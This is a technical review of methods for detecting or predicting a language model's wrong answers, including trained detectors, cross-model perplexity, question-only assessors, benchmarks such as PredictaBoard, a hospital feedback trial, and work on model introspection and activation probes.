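An error detector can learn from a target that is the same for right and wrong answers in a group, partly because the groups can be very small. In a group of three, an answer's own label still determines a third of its target. Averaging also removes some of the noise in single labels.

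Ulmer and colleagues trained detectors for two target models, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, using about 12,000 questions from TriviaQA and as many from CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. They also trained a version on plain right-or-wrong labels. The AUROC was as follows:

| Target model and questions | Stated percentage | Token probabilities | Detector, right-or-wrong labels | Detector, group accuracy |
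|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The detector had the highest AUROC in all four cases, although it saw only text, while the token probabilities came from inside the target model. The group targets made a clear difference only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 got 85% of those questions right, so the detector had relatively few errors to learn from, and one would expect averaging to help most in that situation.

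Group targets improved calibration in every case, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09, against 0.13 to 0.16 for right-or-wrong labels. The comparison may be a little unfair to the right-or-wrong labels, because Ulmer and colleagues weighted that version so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall, which tends to distort probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages were better calibrated than either detector, with an ECE of 0.01, but ranked the answers worse than APRICOT did.

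In a further test, the detector performed fairly well even when it read only the question. Adding the answer improved the results, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning improved them further.

### One detector trained on eight models

APRICOT needs a new detector for each target model. Xiao and colleagues asked whether a single detector could learn from several models' records. They first posted the work in September 2025, and the version published at ICML in 2026 adds a test on database queries.

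The detector, called a Generalized Correctness Model, is Qwen3 8B trained on the answers of eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. All eight answered the same MMLU questions, which gives roughly 80,000 labeled answers. The detector is tested on about 3,500 questions that were not in its training data with any model's answer.

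The detector is itself a language model, larger than some of the models whose answers it checks. It was built from Qwen3 8B and also checks that model's answers. It is separate in that it runs as its own copy, with its own training, and checks answers without calling the model that generated them.

For Llama 3 70B, the results can be compared with the model's own P(True) and with a detector trained only on Llama 3 70B's record:

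| Score for Llama 3 70B's answers on MMLU | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B's own P(True) | 0.584 | 0.200 |
| Detector trained on Llama 3 70B's answers | 0.803 | 0.029 |
| Detector trained on eight models' answers | 0.849 | 0.025 |

A detector about a ninth of the size of the target model ranked the target model's answers far better than the target model did. Most of this difference doesn't show up in accuracy. The eight-model detector classified 82.2% of the answers correctly and P(True) 79.8%, but Llama 3 70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so labeling every answer correct would be nearly as accurate.

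Training on all the records gave an average AUROC of 0.866 across the eight target models, compared with 0.825 for detectors trained on a single model's records. AUROC improved for every target model. The average ECE was about the same, at 0.024 and 0.026 respectively. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with TriviaQA, the average AUROCs were 0.901 and 0.869.

Some of this advantage comes from longer training, because the eight-model detector was trained on eight times as many examples as each single-model detector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the single-model detector had an AUROC of 0.857 and the eight-model detector had 0.890. When Xiao and colleagues trained both until they stopped improving, the figures rose to 0.894 and 0.912. With enough training, a single-model detector therefore matches the standard eight-model version, and the other models' records add about 0.02 to the AUROC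 rather than 0.03.

The TriviaQA results also allow a rough comparison with white-box methods. For Qwen2.5 7B, the eight-model detector had an AUROC of 0.924, while Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's activations for the question and answer, reached 0.94. The two papers chose and graded their questions differently, so a gap of 0.016 means little, but a detector that uses only text seems able to perform nearly as well as one that uses activations.

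In the SQL test, the target models translated questions into SQL database queries. A detector trained on six models' queries had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for single-model detectors. Xiao and colleagues labeled a query correct only if it exactly matched a reference, so a working query could be marked wrong because it was written differently. The detector may therefore have learned some of the reference's conventions as well as what makes a query correct.

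### Coverage at 5% risk

Xiao and colleagues also used the scores to reject answers from Llama 3 70B on MMLU. At a risk of 5%, the eight-model detector allowed 30.0 percentage points more coverage than Llama's own probabilities.

The gain is large in part because P(True) is a weak baseline. Its AUROC of 0.584 is not much better than guessing, and the model gets about 22% of the questions wrong, so reducing the error rate to 5% with P(True) means withholding most of the answers. The detector was also trained on tens of thousands of labeled answers, which P(True) doesn't use. A fairer baseline is the detector trained only on Llama 3 70B's labeled answers. The gain over that detector was 10.8 points, which is still substantial for a change that affects only the training data.

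An operator who can't train a detector can put labeled past answers in a judge model's prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3 32B judge each answer after reading the five most similar past questions, with the target model's answers and their labels. This raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.833 to 0.862 for Llama 3.1 8B. The eight-model detector did better on both, at 0.865 and 0.890, and was much better calibrated. The prompt method took about 2.6 seconds per answer, about 20 times as long as the detector, and it didn't help when the judge was the smaller Qwen3 8B.

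### What the detector relies on

To find out where the predictions come from, Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on less of the input. One version read only the question, and another read the question and the letter the target model had chosen. The AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's answers was:

| Input | Trained on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
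| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A detector that sees only the question can learn which types of question the target model tends to get wrong. If it also sees the letter of the chosen answer, it can use its own knowledge of the facts. For example, if Qwen3 8B's training makes option B likely and the target model chose C, the answer is suspect. The full response also shows how the target model phrased its answer, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4".

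Most of the predictive power comes from the question. The eight-model detector's AUROC is 0.390 above chance, and the question alone accounts for 0.281 of that, or 72%. The letter adds 0.071 and the rest of the response adds 0.038. These shares depend on the order in which the inputs are added, and adding the answer first would probably increase its share and reduce the question's.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the last gain to phrasing. That may be too narrow, because the full response also contains the model's reasoning. This experiment can't separate the effect of detecting a wrong step in a calculation from the effect of detecting a hesitant tone.

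They also argue that the ability to check facts carries over between models, since adding the letter raised the eight-model detector's accuracy by 7 points and the single-model detector's by only 4. But the gains in AUROC were nearly the same, at 0.071 and 0.075 respectively.

In another experiment they removed the target model's name from the prompt of the version that reads the letter. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.847, although accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. So the detector can rank answers almost as well without the model's name, and it is unlikely to identify the model by style from a single letter. The errors are regular, as the method assumes, but on an exam like MMLU much of the regularity seems to be common to language models in general, and the detector largely learns which questions are hard and which answers are implausible. It may be less useful where it lacks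 knowledge of the facts, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

If models share so much of the signal, an operator might do without correctness labels and take the score from a different model. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried this with GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time. They showed the user GPT-4's answer to a multiple-choice question and took the confidence from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model.

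The score was the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer. If GPT-4 chose C and Llama 2 was 95% sure of B, the score was still 0.95. The method doesn't check GPT-4's answer, so it can work only if the questions that make Llama 2 unsure are also the ones GPT-4 gets wrong.

Llama 2's probabilities can help identify which of GPT-4's answers are likely to be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on 12 question sets and reported the average accuracy over all coverage levels, which is one minus the AURC. Ranking GPT-4's answers by its stated confidence gave an AURC of 0.195, while ranking them by Llama 2's probabilities gave 0.179 and a random order gave 0.265. Llama 2's probabilities did better than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the 12 sets. Llama 2 13B answered only 47% of the questions correctly, compared with GPT-4's 73.5%, but its probabilities were about as useful as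 GPT-4's stated confidence.

Combining the two scores lowered the AURC to 0.166. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so its confidence alone could not rank those answers. Llama 2's probability broke these ties, even with a weight as small as 0.001. Adding repeated sampling from GPT-4 lowered the AURC to 0.154 but required extra calls.

### Cross-model perplexity

Gorbett and Jana's method uses a second model, the verifier, to score the target model's answer. The verifier reads the question and the answer in a single pass and gives each token of the answer a probability. The cross-model perplexity is $1/\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities, and the system withholds answers with a high perplexity. Suppose the target model outputs "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, and the verifier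 gives "1942" a probability of 0.02. If the year is one token, the perplexity is 50. If the target model had output "1941" and the verifier had given it a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1.

The same pass yields a second score, cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the verifier was at each position whatever token the target model wrote. Gorbett and Jana tested both scores on pairs of open-weight models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was:

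| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with context |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own entropy | 0.596 | 0.731 |
| Target model's own perplexity | 0.606 | 0.656 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.658 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.627 | 0.742 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity was clearly the best of the four. It can catch errors that the target model makes with confidence, provided the verifier doesn't make them too. In the most extreme case, with OLMo 7B as the target and Qwen2.5 7B as the verifier, OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503 and cross-model perplexity had one of 0.895. The AUROC on MMLU was unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the two models, so the verifier didn't have to be the stronger one. Some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size but from different families.

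On TriviaQA, the verifier's perplexity did worse than the target model's own entropy. With Mistral 7B as the target and Qwen2.5 7B as the verifier, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. The two models were almost equally accurate on this dataset, and Gorbett and Jana think that models of similar ability may lack the same facts. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy on TriviaQA did have a higher AUROC. Without labels, an operator would have trouble knowing in advance which of the two scores to use, or whether a given pair of models works.

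An operator can set a threshold for a target coverage without labels, for example by withholding the 20% of answers with the highest perplexity. In this sense, Gorbett and Jana are right that the method can be used for selective prediction without labels. But the scores don't give the error rate among the other 80%, so setting a threshold for a target error rate requires at least a small set of graded answers.

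Using the answer's probability also worked better than asking the verifier whether the answer was correct. On grade-school math problems, Gorbett and Jana asked the verifier that question and used the probability of "Yes" to decide which problems to pass to a stronger model. This worked no better than choosing problems at random. Xiao and colleagues' detector answers nearly the same question, but it was trained on labels. The contrast suggests that much of a detector's value comes from that training, although the tasks and models differed.

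### Predicting the path of a response

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, detect hallucinations without drawing extra samples or using a second model to judge the answer, but their method requires responses that people have already labeled as factual or hallucinated.

An embedding model turns each token of a response into a list of numbers, so the response becomes a path through a high-dimensional space. Wilson and Akrout reduce each point on the path to its 500 most important components and add some of their products and powers, which gives a vector $z_k$ for token $k$. They then look for a matrix $A$ that makes $A z_k$ as close as possible to the next vector, $z_{k+1}$. They fit one matrix, $A_c$, to the factual responses and another, $A_h$, to the hallucinated ones.

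For a new response, the method calculates how far each matrix's predictions miss at every step and combines the misses into totals $E_c$ and $E_h$. The score is

$$\Delta E = E_h - E_c.$$

In a one-dimensional version, suppose factual text multiplies the current value by 0.9 at each step and hallucinated text multiplies it by 0.5. If a response moves from 1.00 to 0.88, the factual rule is off by 0.02 and the hallucinated rule by 0.38. The score is the second error minus the first, or 0.36. A positive score suggests factual text, and a negative score suggests a hallucination.

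On summaries from the HaluEval collection, with 2,000 entries for fitting and 8,000 for testing, the AUROC ranged from 0.877 with a small embedding model to 0.999 with one based on Llama 3 8B. Longer summaries were easier to classify. With the small embedding model, the share classified correctly (averaged over the two classes) rose from 80.1% for all summaries to 92.5% for those of at least 150 tokens.

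An AUROC of 0.999 is suspiciously high, because whether a summary is faithful depends on the document it summarizes, and the method embeds only the response. HaluEval pairs reference summaries with versions that a language model wrote to contain errors, so the two matrices may be separating two styles of writing. Results on other text are much more modest. On FELM, a set of labeled sentences from several fields, the method classified 68.4% correctly with the best embedding model, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4 acting as a judge. On sentences from generated biographies, its best average precision for finding false statements was 85.3%, compared with 82.0% for SelfCheckGPT and 73.0% for random scores. Wilson and Akrout chose the threshold that gave the best classification result on each set, and the biography test used only 32 passages, so results on new text could well be lower.

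## A separate detector that reads only the question

A more restricted kind of detector reads only the question and decides before the target model runs. If it rejects the question, the operator doesn't pay for an answer and the user doesn't wait for one. At a coverage of 70%, the operator pays for 70 calls to the target model per 100 questions, whereas a detector that reads the answers needs all 100.

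Researchers call this kind of predictor an assessor. The operator trains it on past questions and correctness labels, without the answers. *Reject Before You Run* (2022) was an early use of assessors with language models. According to *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), small language models predicted how larger ones would perform on certain tasks, which almost halved errors and computing costs.

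Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that this approach has a safety benefit. Training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive, but these answers can't mislead an assessor that reads only the question.

### What an assessor cannot detect

An assessor can estimate how often the target model gets similar questions right, but it cannot detect that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408 on one run and 418 on the next. The assessor gives both answers the same score because it reads only the question, while a detector that also reads the answer can accept 408 and reject 418.

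This limits how well even a perfect assessor can rank answers. Take 100 questions, half of them easy ones that the model gets right 90% of the time and half hard ones that it gets right 50% of the time. The best possible scores are 0.9 for every easy question and 0.5 for every hard one. On average, the easy questions produce 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the hard questions 25 of each. Of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 1,125 are in the correct order and 850 are tied, so

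$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1125 + 0.5 \times 850}{2100} \approx 0.74.$$

The limit disappears if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, because the question then determines whether the answer is right. But the assessor would still have to predict which hard questions the model gets right, and that may be as difficult as answering them.

Xiao and colleagues' detector likewise ranked answers less well when it read only the question than when it also read the response. Probes on the model's hidden states for the question also work before the model writes anything, but they need access to the model's internals.

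### PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for pairs of a target model and an assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues use an example of two driving systems to explain why they score the pair. One system fails to detect pedestrians mainly at night, while the other fails less often overall, but at random. The first is safer because the driver knows when to take over.

The researchers collected the right and wrong answers of 41 models from existing results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with 11,383 questions. Of these models, 38 had open weights and three were versions of GPT-4o. The researchers split the questions at random into training, validation and test sets.

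They turned each question into numbers in four ways. The simplest counts short sequences of words or characters. Two older methods, Word2Vec and FastText, represent the question through its individual words, and a newer embedding model from OpenAI represents the text as a whole. For each of the 41 models and each representation, they trained three classifiers to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Two were forms of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the third, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. This gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs.

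The main score is the largest coverage at which the risk stays within a set tolerance of 5%, 10% or 20%. In the ten-answer example from the start, the score is 70% at a tolerance of 20%, because showing an eighth answer raises the risk to 25%. At a tolerance of 10%, it is 40%. A model that always fails scores zero, although it would rank at the top if only the assessor's predictions were scored, since its failures are perfectly predictable.

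The results were weak on familiar questions, those from the same exam as the training questions. For most pairs, the AUROC was close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. None of the four representations was consistently the best. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these performed worse than the simple classifiers.

The best pairs still had good coverage at a tolerance of 20%, which is not very demanding because the most accurate model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, was right about 75% of the time without any rejection. Coverage dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, although a perfect assessor for that GPT-4o model would have a coverage of 0.75/0.95, or about 79%, at 5%. At stricter limits, coverage was near zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so operators should compare them at the error rate they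 will tolerate in use.

Assessors did well only for the more accurate models. For the weak models, the most detailed representation gave worse predictions than the crudest, which suggests that the assessors were memorizing chance patterns in the training set. A weak model probably gets many multiple-choice questions right by luck, which an assessor can't predict from the question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at five questions that GPT-4o got wrong, the ones where the best assessor had been most confident it would succeed (94% to 97%). The questions were short and looked easy, and the researchers conclude that GPT-4o was at fault, but at least two of the questions seem to be flawed. One asks for an expression equal to the number of shirts in a store, and at least three of the options equal the correct total of 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists the right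 answer twice, with the spellings "prokaryotic" and "procaryotic", so GPT-4o may have been marked wrong for choosing the wrong spelling.

### Rating what a question demands

The classifiers in PredictaBoard have to learn which features of a text make it difficult. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by the abilities it requires.

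They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high). Each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could answer the question to about a tenth. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A 19th score, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about overlapping categories might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's beliefs.

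GPT-4o assigns the ratings. In the version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title, five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

The 19 numbers then go into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first ask whether the logical reasoning level is above 3, then whether the question needs advanced chemistry. Zhou and colleagues trained one forest for each of 15 target models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses the average of the question's word embeddings, and the other is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the ECE:

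| Target model | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 / 0.014 | 0.852 / 0.041 | 0.879 / 0.039 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.025 | 0.848 / 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.870 / 0.011 | 0.831 / 0.040 | 0.864 / 0.040 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.811 / 0.007 | 0.780 / 0.029 | 0.817 / 0.052 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.786 / 0.004 | 0.784 / 0.012 | 0.794 / 0.026 |
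| Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |

On familiar questions, the ratings are much better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but no better at ranking. The fine-tuned model had the higher AUROC for ten of the 15 target models. The two are about equal for rejection, where ranking matters more than calibration. The stronger reasons to use the ratings are that they lose less of their accuracy on unfamiliar questions and that a person can read them to see why a question looks risky.

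All three predictors did far better here than the assessors in PredictaBoard. Even the plain word embeddings reached 0.805, while PredictaBoard's best assessors came near 0.7. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. PredictaBoard uses one exam, whereas Zhou and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks of very unequal difficulty. GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of the questions in one benchmark on dates but only 27% in one on chemistry, so a predictor can rank many pairs correctly just by recognizing the type of question.

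The questions were also unusually clean. Zhou and colleagues removed more than a quarter of their 21,996 questions, mostly because the reference answer looked doubtful, the wording was ambiguous or two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. Removing them makes sense for studying abilities, but an operator can't remove such questions from what users ask, and errors on them are probably among the hardest to predict.

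The ratings are also expensive. Training the random forest takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But GPT-4o has to rate every new question on each rubric and write out its reasoning, which can easily cost more than the answer the operator hopes to avoid paying for. This cost can be reduced, because Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict success about as well as all of them, and that Llama 3.1 8B can do the rating instead, with moderately worse predictions.

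### Report cards

In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ask the target model itself to predict how well it will answer. This still requires a call to the target model, but a non-reasoning model only has to read the question and write one word. They intend this for phones and laptops, where a small model could answer the questions it can handle and send the rest to a larger one.

They tested 11 models, from MobileLLM with 0.9 billion parameters to GPT OSS with 120 billion, on medical, factual, mathematical, coding and general exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B graded every answer as "great", "ok" or "bad". Before answering, each model had to predict from the question alone the grade its answer would get. The small models typically did no better than random guessing, while reasoning models often did better.

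The researchers then added a report card to the prompt. For each of the five question sets, it describes the questions and gives the grade that the model received most often in the past. It also lists the most common grade in each subject of the general exam. Because the card is only text, it also works with closed models. As an alternative for the four smallest models, they fine-tuned each one to predict its grades without a card. The average change in prediction accuracy over the five question sets, in percentage points, was:

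| Model | With report card | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

Among the seven larger models, the report card helped Llama 3.3 70B most, by 37 points. The changes for the other six ranged from −1 to +15 points. The 55-point gain in Ashley and colleagues' summary is the best case, and the median gain over all 11 models was 8 points.

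Even the large gains may be of little use for rejecting individual answers. Llama 3.2 1B's most common grade was "bad" on four of the five question sets. By copying that grade from its card, the model could predict most of its results correctly without distinguishing any two questions in the same set, so its AUROC within each set would be 0.5. It would have learned only which kinds of question to avoid. That helps when a phone must choose between a small model and a large one, but not when an operator has already chosen a model for one kind of question.

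The measurements are also rough. Ashley and colleagues tested the unaided predictions on one subset of the questions and the report cards on another, so some of each change may come from differences between the subsets. The largest gain, 91 points for Llama 3.2 1B, was on a math competition with 30 problems, only about eight of which were in the test set. The judge graded clarity and formatting as well as accuracy, so a correct answer could still be rated "bad".

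### A trial in a hospital

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-only predictor on a system in daily use at an academic medical center. Staff there can ask a language model about a patient from within the patient's electronic record, and can rate the reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The predictor estimates the chance of a thumbs-down before the model replies.

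The detector is a logistic regression with four inputs: an embedding of the question, the user's job, the user's department, and which of two models will answer. The researchers trained it on eight weeks of feedback and used the next four weeks to choose the inputs and settings. They then tested it over 19 weeks, predicting each week's feedback and adding it to the training data afterward. After cleaning, they had 878 rated replies, 427 of them in the test period.

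| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question, job, department and model | 0.719 |
| Job, department and model | 0.715 |
| Department only | 0.661 |
| Question only | 0.618 |

Unell and colleagues emphasize that adding context raised the AUROC from 0.618 to 0.719. The second row shows that the predictor did almost as well without the question, and a difference of 0.004 is far too small to mean anything with 427 replies. A few hundred examples may not be enough to learn from an embedding with thousands of numbers. GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing when the researchers asked it to predict the feedback, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53.

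The paper reports how many replies the predictor would have withheld at several thresholds. The coverage and the share of thumbs-down follow from those counts:

| Replies withheld | Thumbs-down among those withheld | Coverage | Thumbs-down among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 39.3% |
| 25 | 22 (88%) | 94.1% | 36.3% |
| 135 | 80 (59%) | 68.4% | 30.1% |
| 263 | 138 (52%) | 38.4% | 18.3% |

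Unell and colleagues suggest the strictest of these settings for abstention because it would have withheld only three replies that users liked. But it would have changed very little, since users would still have disliked more than a third of the replies they saw. Halving that share would have required withholding more than 60% of replies.

A predictor that relies so heavily on context also withholds answers based on who is asking. Over the whole study, patient flow coordinators gave a thumbs-down to 69% of the replies they rated, and nurse practitioners to 17%. With a threshold, the system would tend to withhold answers from the coordinators and give them to the nurse practitioners, largely regardless of the question. The hospital might learn more by asking the coordinators what they need than by withholding answers from them.

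This kind of feedback is also a poor substitute for correctness labels. A user may dislike a correct reply because it is too long or leaves out a detail. In cardiology, one physician complained of false information, which is an error in the usual sense, while another objected that a summary omitted the patient's pacemaker and earlier stents. Users rated only 1.6% of the 74,729 interactions, and residents gave ratings much less often than registered nurses, so the ratings may not represent the replies that most users see.

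Users may also give a thumbs-up to a reply because they didn't notice an error in it. Cardiology physicians disliked 9 of the 10 replies they rated, while nurse practitioners in the same department disliked 1 of 40. Unell and colleagues think the physicians expect more specific answers, and the two groups may also ask for different things. But if the reason is that physicians are better at spotting mistakes, a detector trained on this feedback would learn to accept replies whose errors went unnoticed. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the replies each group rated against the patients' records.

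## Does a model know more about its errors than an outsider can?

If a model's internal states hold information about its own correctness that outsiders can't get, detectors that read only text will miss it. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), an early paper on detecting hallucinations from hidden states, argued that a second model reading only the text could not get the same features "directly and efficiently". But Xiao and colleagues, who trained one detector on eight models' answers, concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

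These positions concern two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The rereading claim is that a model judges its own answer better than another model would when both read it as text. The activation claim is that the activations a model computes while answering carry information that a reader of the text can't recover.

The activation claim is about how large a practical advantage the model's own activations give, hence the word "efficiently". Running the same text through the same model again reproduces its activations, apart from rounding, so someone with the full text and the weights could work out everything the activations contain. An outsider doesn't have the weights and must learn from a limited number of labeled answers how the text relates to the model's errors. The disadvantage is absolute rather than practical when the outsider can't see some of the text, such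 as a hidden chain of thought.

### Rereading answers

Xiao and colleagues tested the rereading claim by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct.

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, so Llama had no advantage in judging its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%, and a model that can answer a question correctly can also recognize a wrong answer from either model.

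When Llama and Qwen saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success. In one comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues found similar trends in other model families and without fine-tuning.

Accuracy is an insensitive measure here, because a predictor that always predicted "correct" would match both figures. The result is evidence against a large advantage for self-judgment, but an AUROC for each pairing would better test for a small one.

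Xiao and colleagues also point out that a model's behavior depends on settings it may know nothing about. Compressing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits barely changed its overall accuracy on MMLU, but it changed whether the model was right on 20% of the questions. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B changed this on 15.2% of questions, and raising the temperature of Qwen2.5 7B from 0 to 0.7 changed it on 8.7%. This is a good argument against relying on what a model learned in training about its abilities. It is a weaker argument against the activation claim, because a compressed model computes different activations and a probe can read those.

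### Introspection

Research on introspection offers better evidence for privileged access. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behavior better than a second model does, even when the second model has been trained on records of the first model's behavior.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict what the model will do in other cases. It compares each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for every family tested. Some of that advantage could come from a reasoning model's access to its own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write one.

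*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 500 prompts to begin its replies with randomly assigned words. Afterward, the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although the training had included no such questions. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and a question about the prompt called up the same word.

Other results are less favorable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' statements about language with the probabilities they assign to it, both within and across models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report in tests of this kind. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' self-descriptions are generic. Models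 agree strongly on how often they would say yes to various questions, so a model can describe itself fairly well by describing a typical model. The paper adds that ordinary training doesn't select for self-knowledge, so training that does might still produce it.

Most of this research is about behavior, but a model could predict every answer it will give and still be unable to identify the wrong ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites a 2022 study of correctness by Kadavath and colleagues. The study found that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, and that several could learn to predict whether they knew an answer. These results show that a model can estimate its own correctness, but not whether an outsider could do it equally well.

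### Gnosis

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) use a detector called Gnosis to argue for using activations. Most probes read the hidden state of one token, but Gnosis reads the final layer's hidden states across the whole question and answer. It also reads the attention maps, which record how much weight the model gave each earlier token when it processed a later one.

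Gnosis shrinks the target model's hidden states and attention maps to a fixed size, so a long answer takes no more computation than a short one. One small network summarizes how the hidden states change along the text, and another detects patterns in the attention maps across layers. A third combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Together the three networks have about 5 million parameters, and the target model does not change.

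On answers from Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for competition math, 0.87 for trivia and 0.80 for MMLU-Pro. A probe on the final answer token had 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Ghasemabadi and Niu also compared Gnosis with judges that read only the text. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and two reward models, which are models trained to score responses. The AUROC for two of the target models was as follows:

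| Target model | Questions | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Competition math | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Competition math | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-20B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The paper says Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges, but Gemini outperformed it on two of the three question sets for gpt-oss-20B, the largest target model in the test.

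Unlike Gnosis, the judges also had no record of the target model's mistakes. For each target model, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis on that model's graded answers to about 14,000 math problems and 40,000 trivia questions. The reward models were trained on general preferences between responses, and Gemini had only a prompt. Xiao and colleagues' detectors show how much a record of the target model's mistakes helps a system that reads only text, so the comparison can't separate the value of the activations from the value of the labels.

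Another experiment in the paper suggests that the activations don't have to be the target model's own. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and used it to judge the answers of two larger Qwen3 models. The larger models' hidden states have a different size, so presumably the 1.7B model processed their answers as text and Gnosis used the resulting activations. On the 4B model's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.93 for math, compared with 0.96 for a Gnosis trained on the 4B model itself. The figures were 0.86 and 0.89 for trivia, and 0.81 and 0.82 for MMLU-Pro.

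If that reading is right, an outside model less than half the target model's size, with no labels from the target, came within 0.03 of the result obtained from the target's own activations. The two models were closely related, though, and the paper reports that the method transfers best between models that write in a similar style.

### IntroLM

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before a model answers, whether it will succeed. The system adds a token to the end of the prompt, and a small classifier reads that token's hidden state. Training also adjusts how the model processes this token, through added weights that apply only to it. The system discards the token before the model starts to write, so the answers stay the same.

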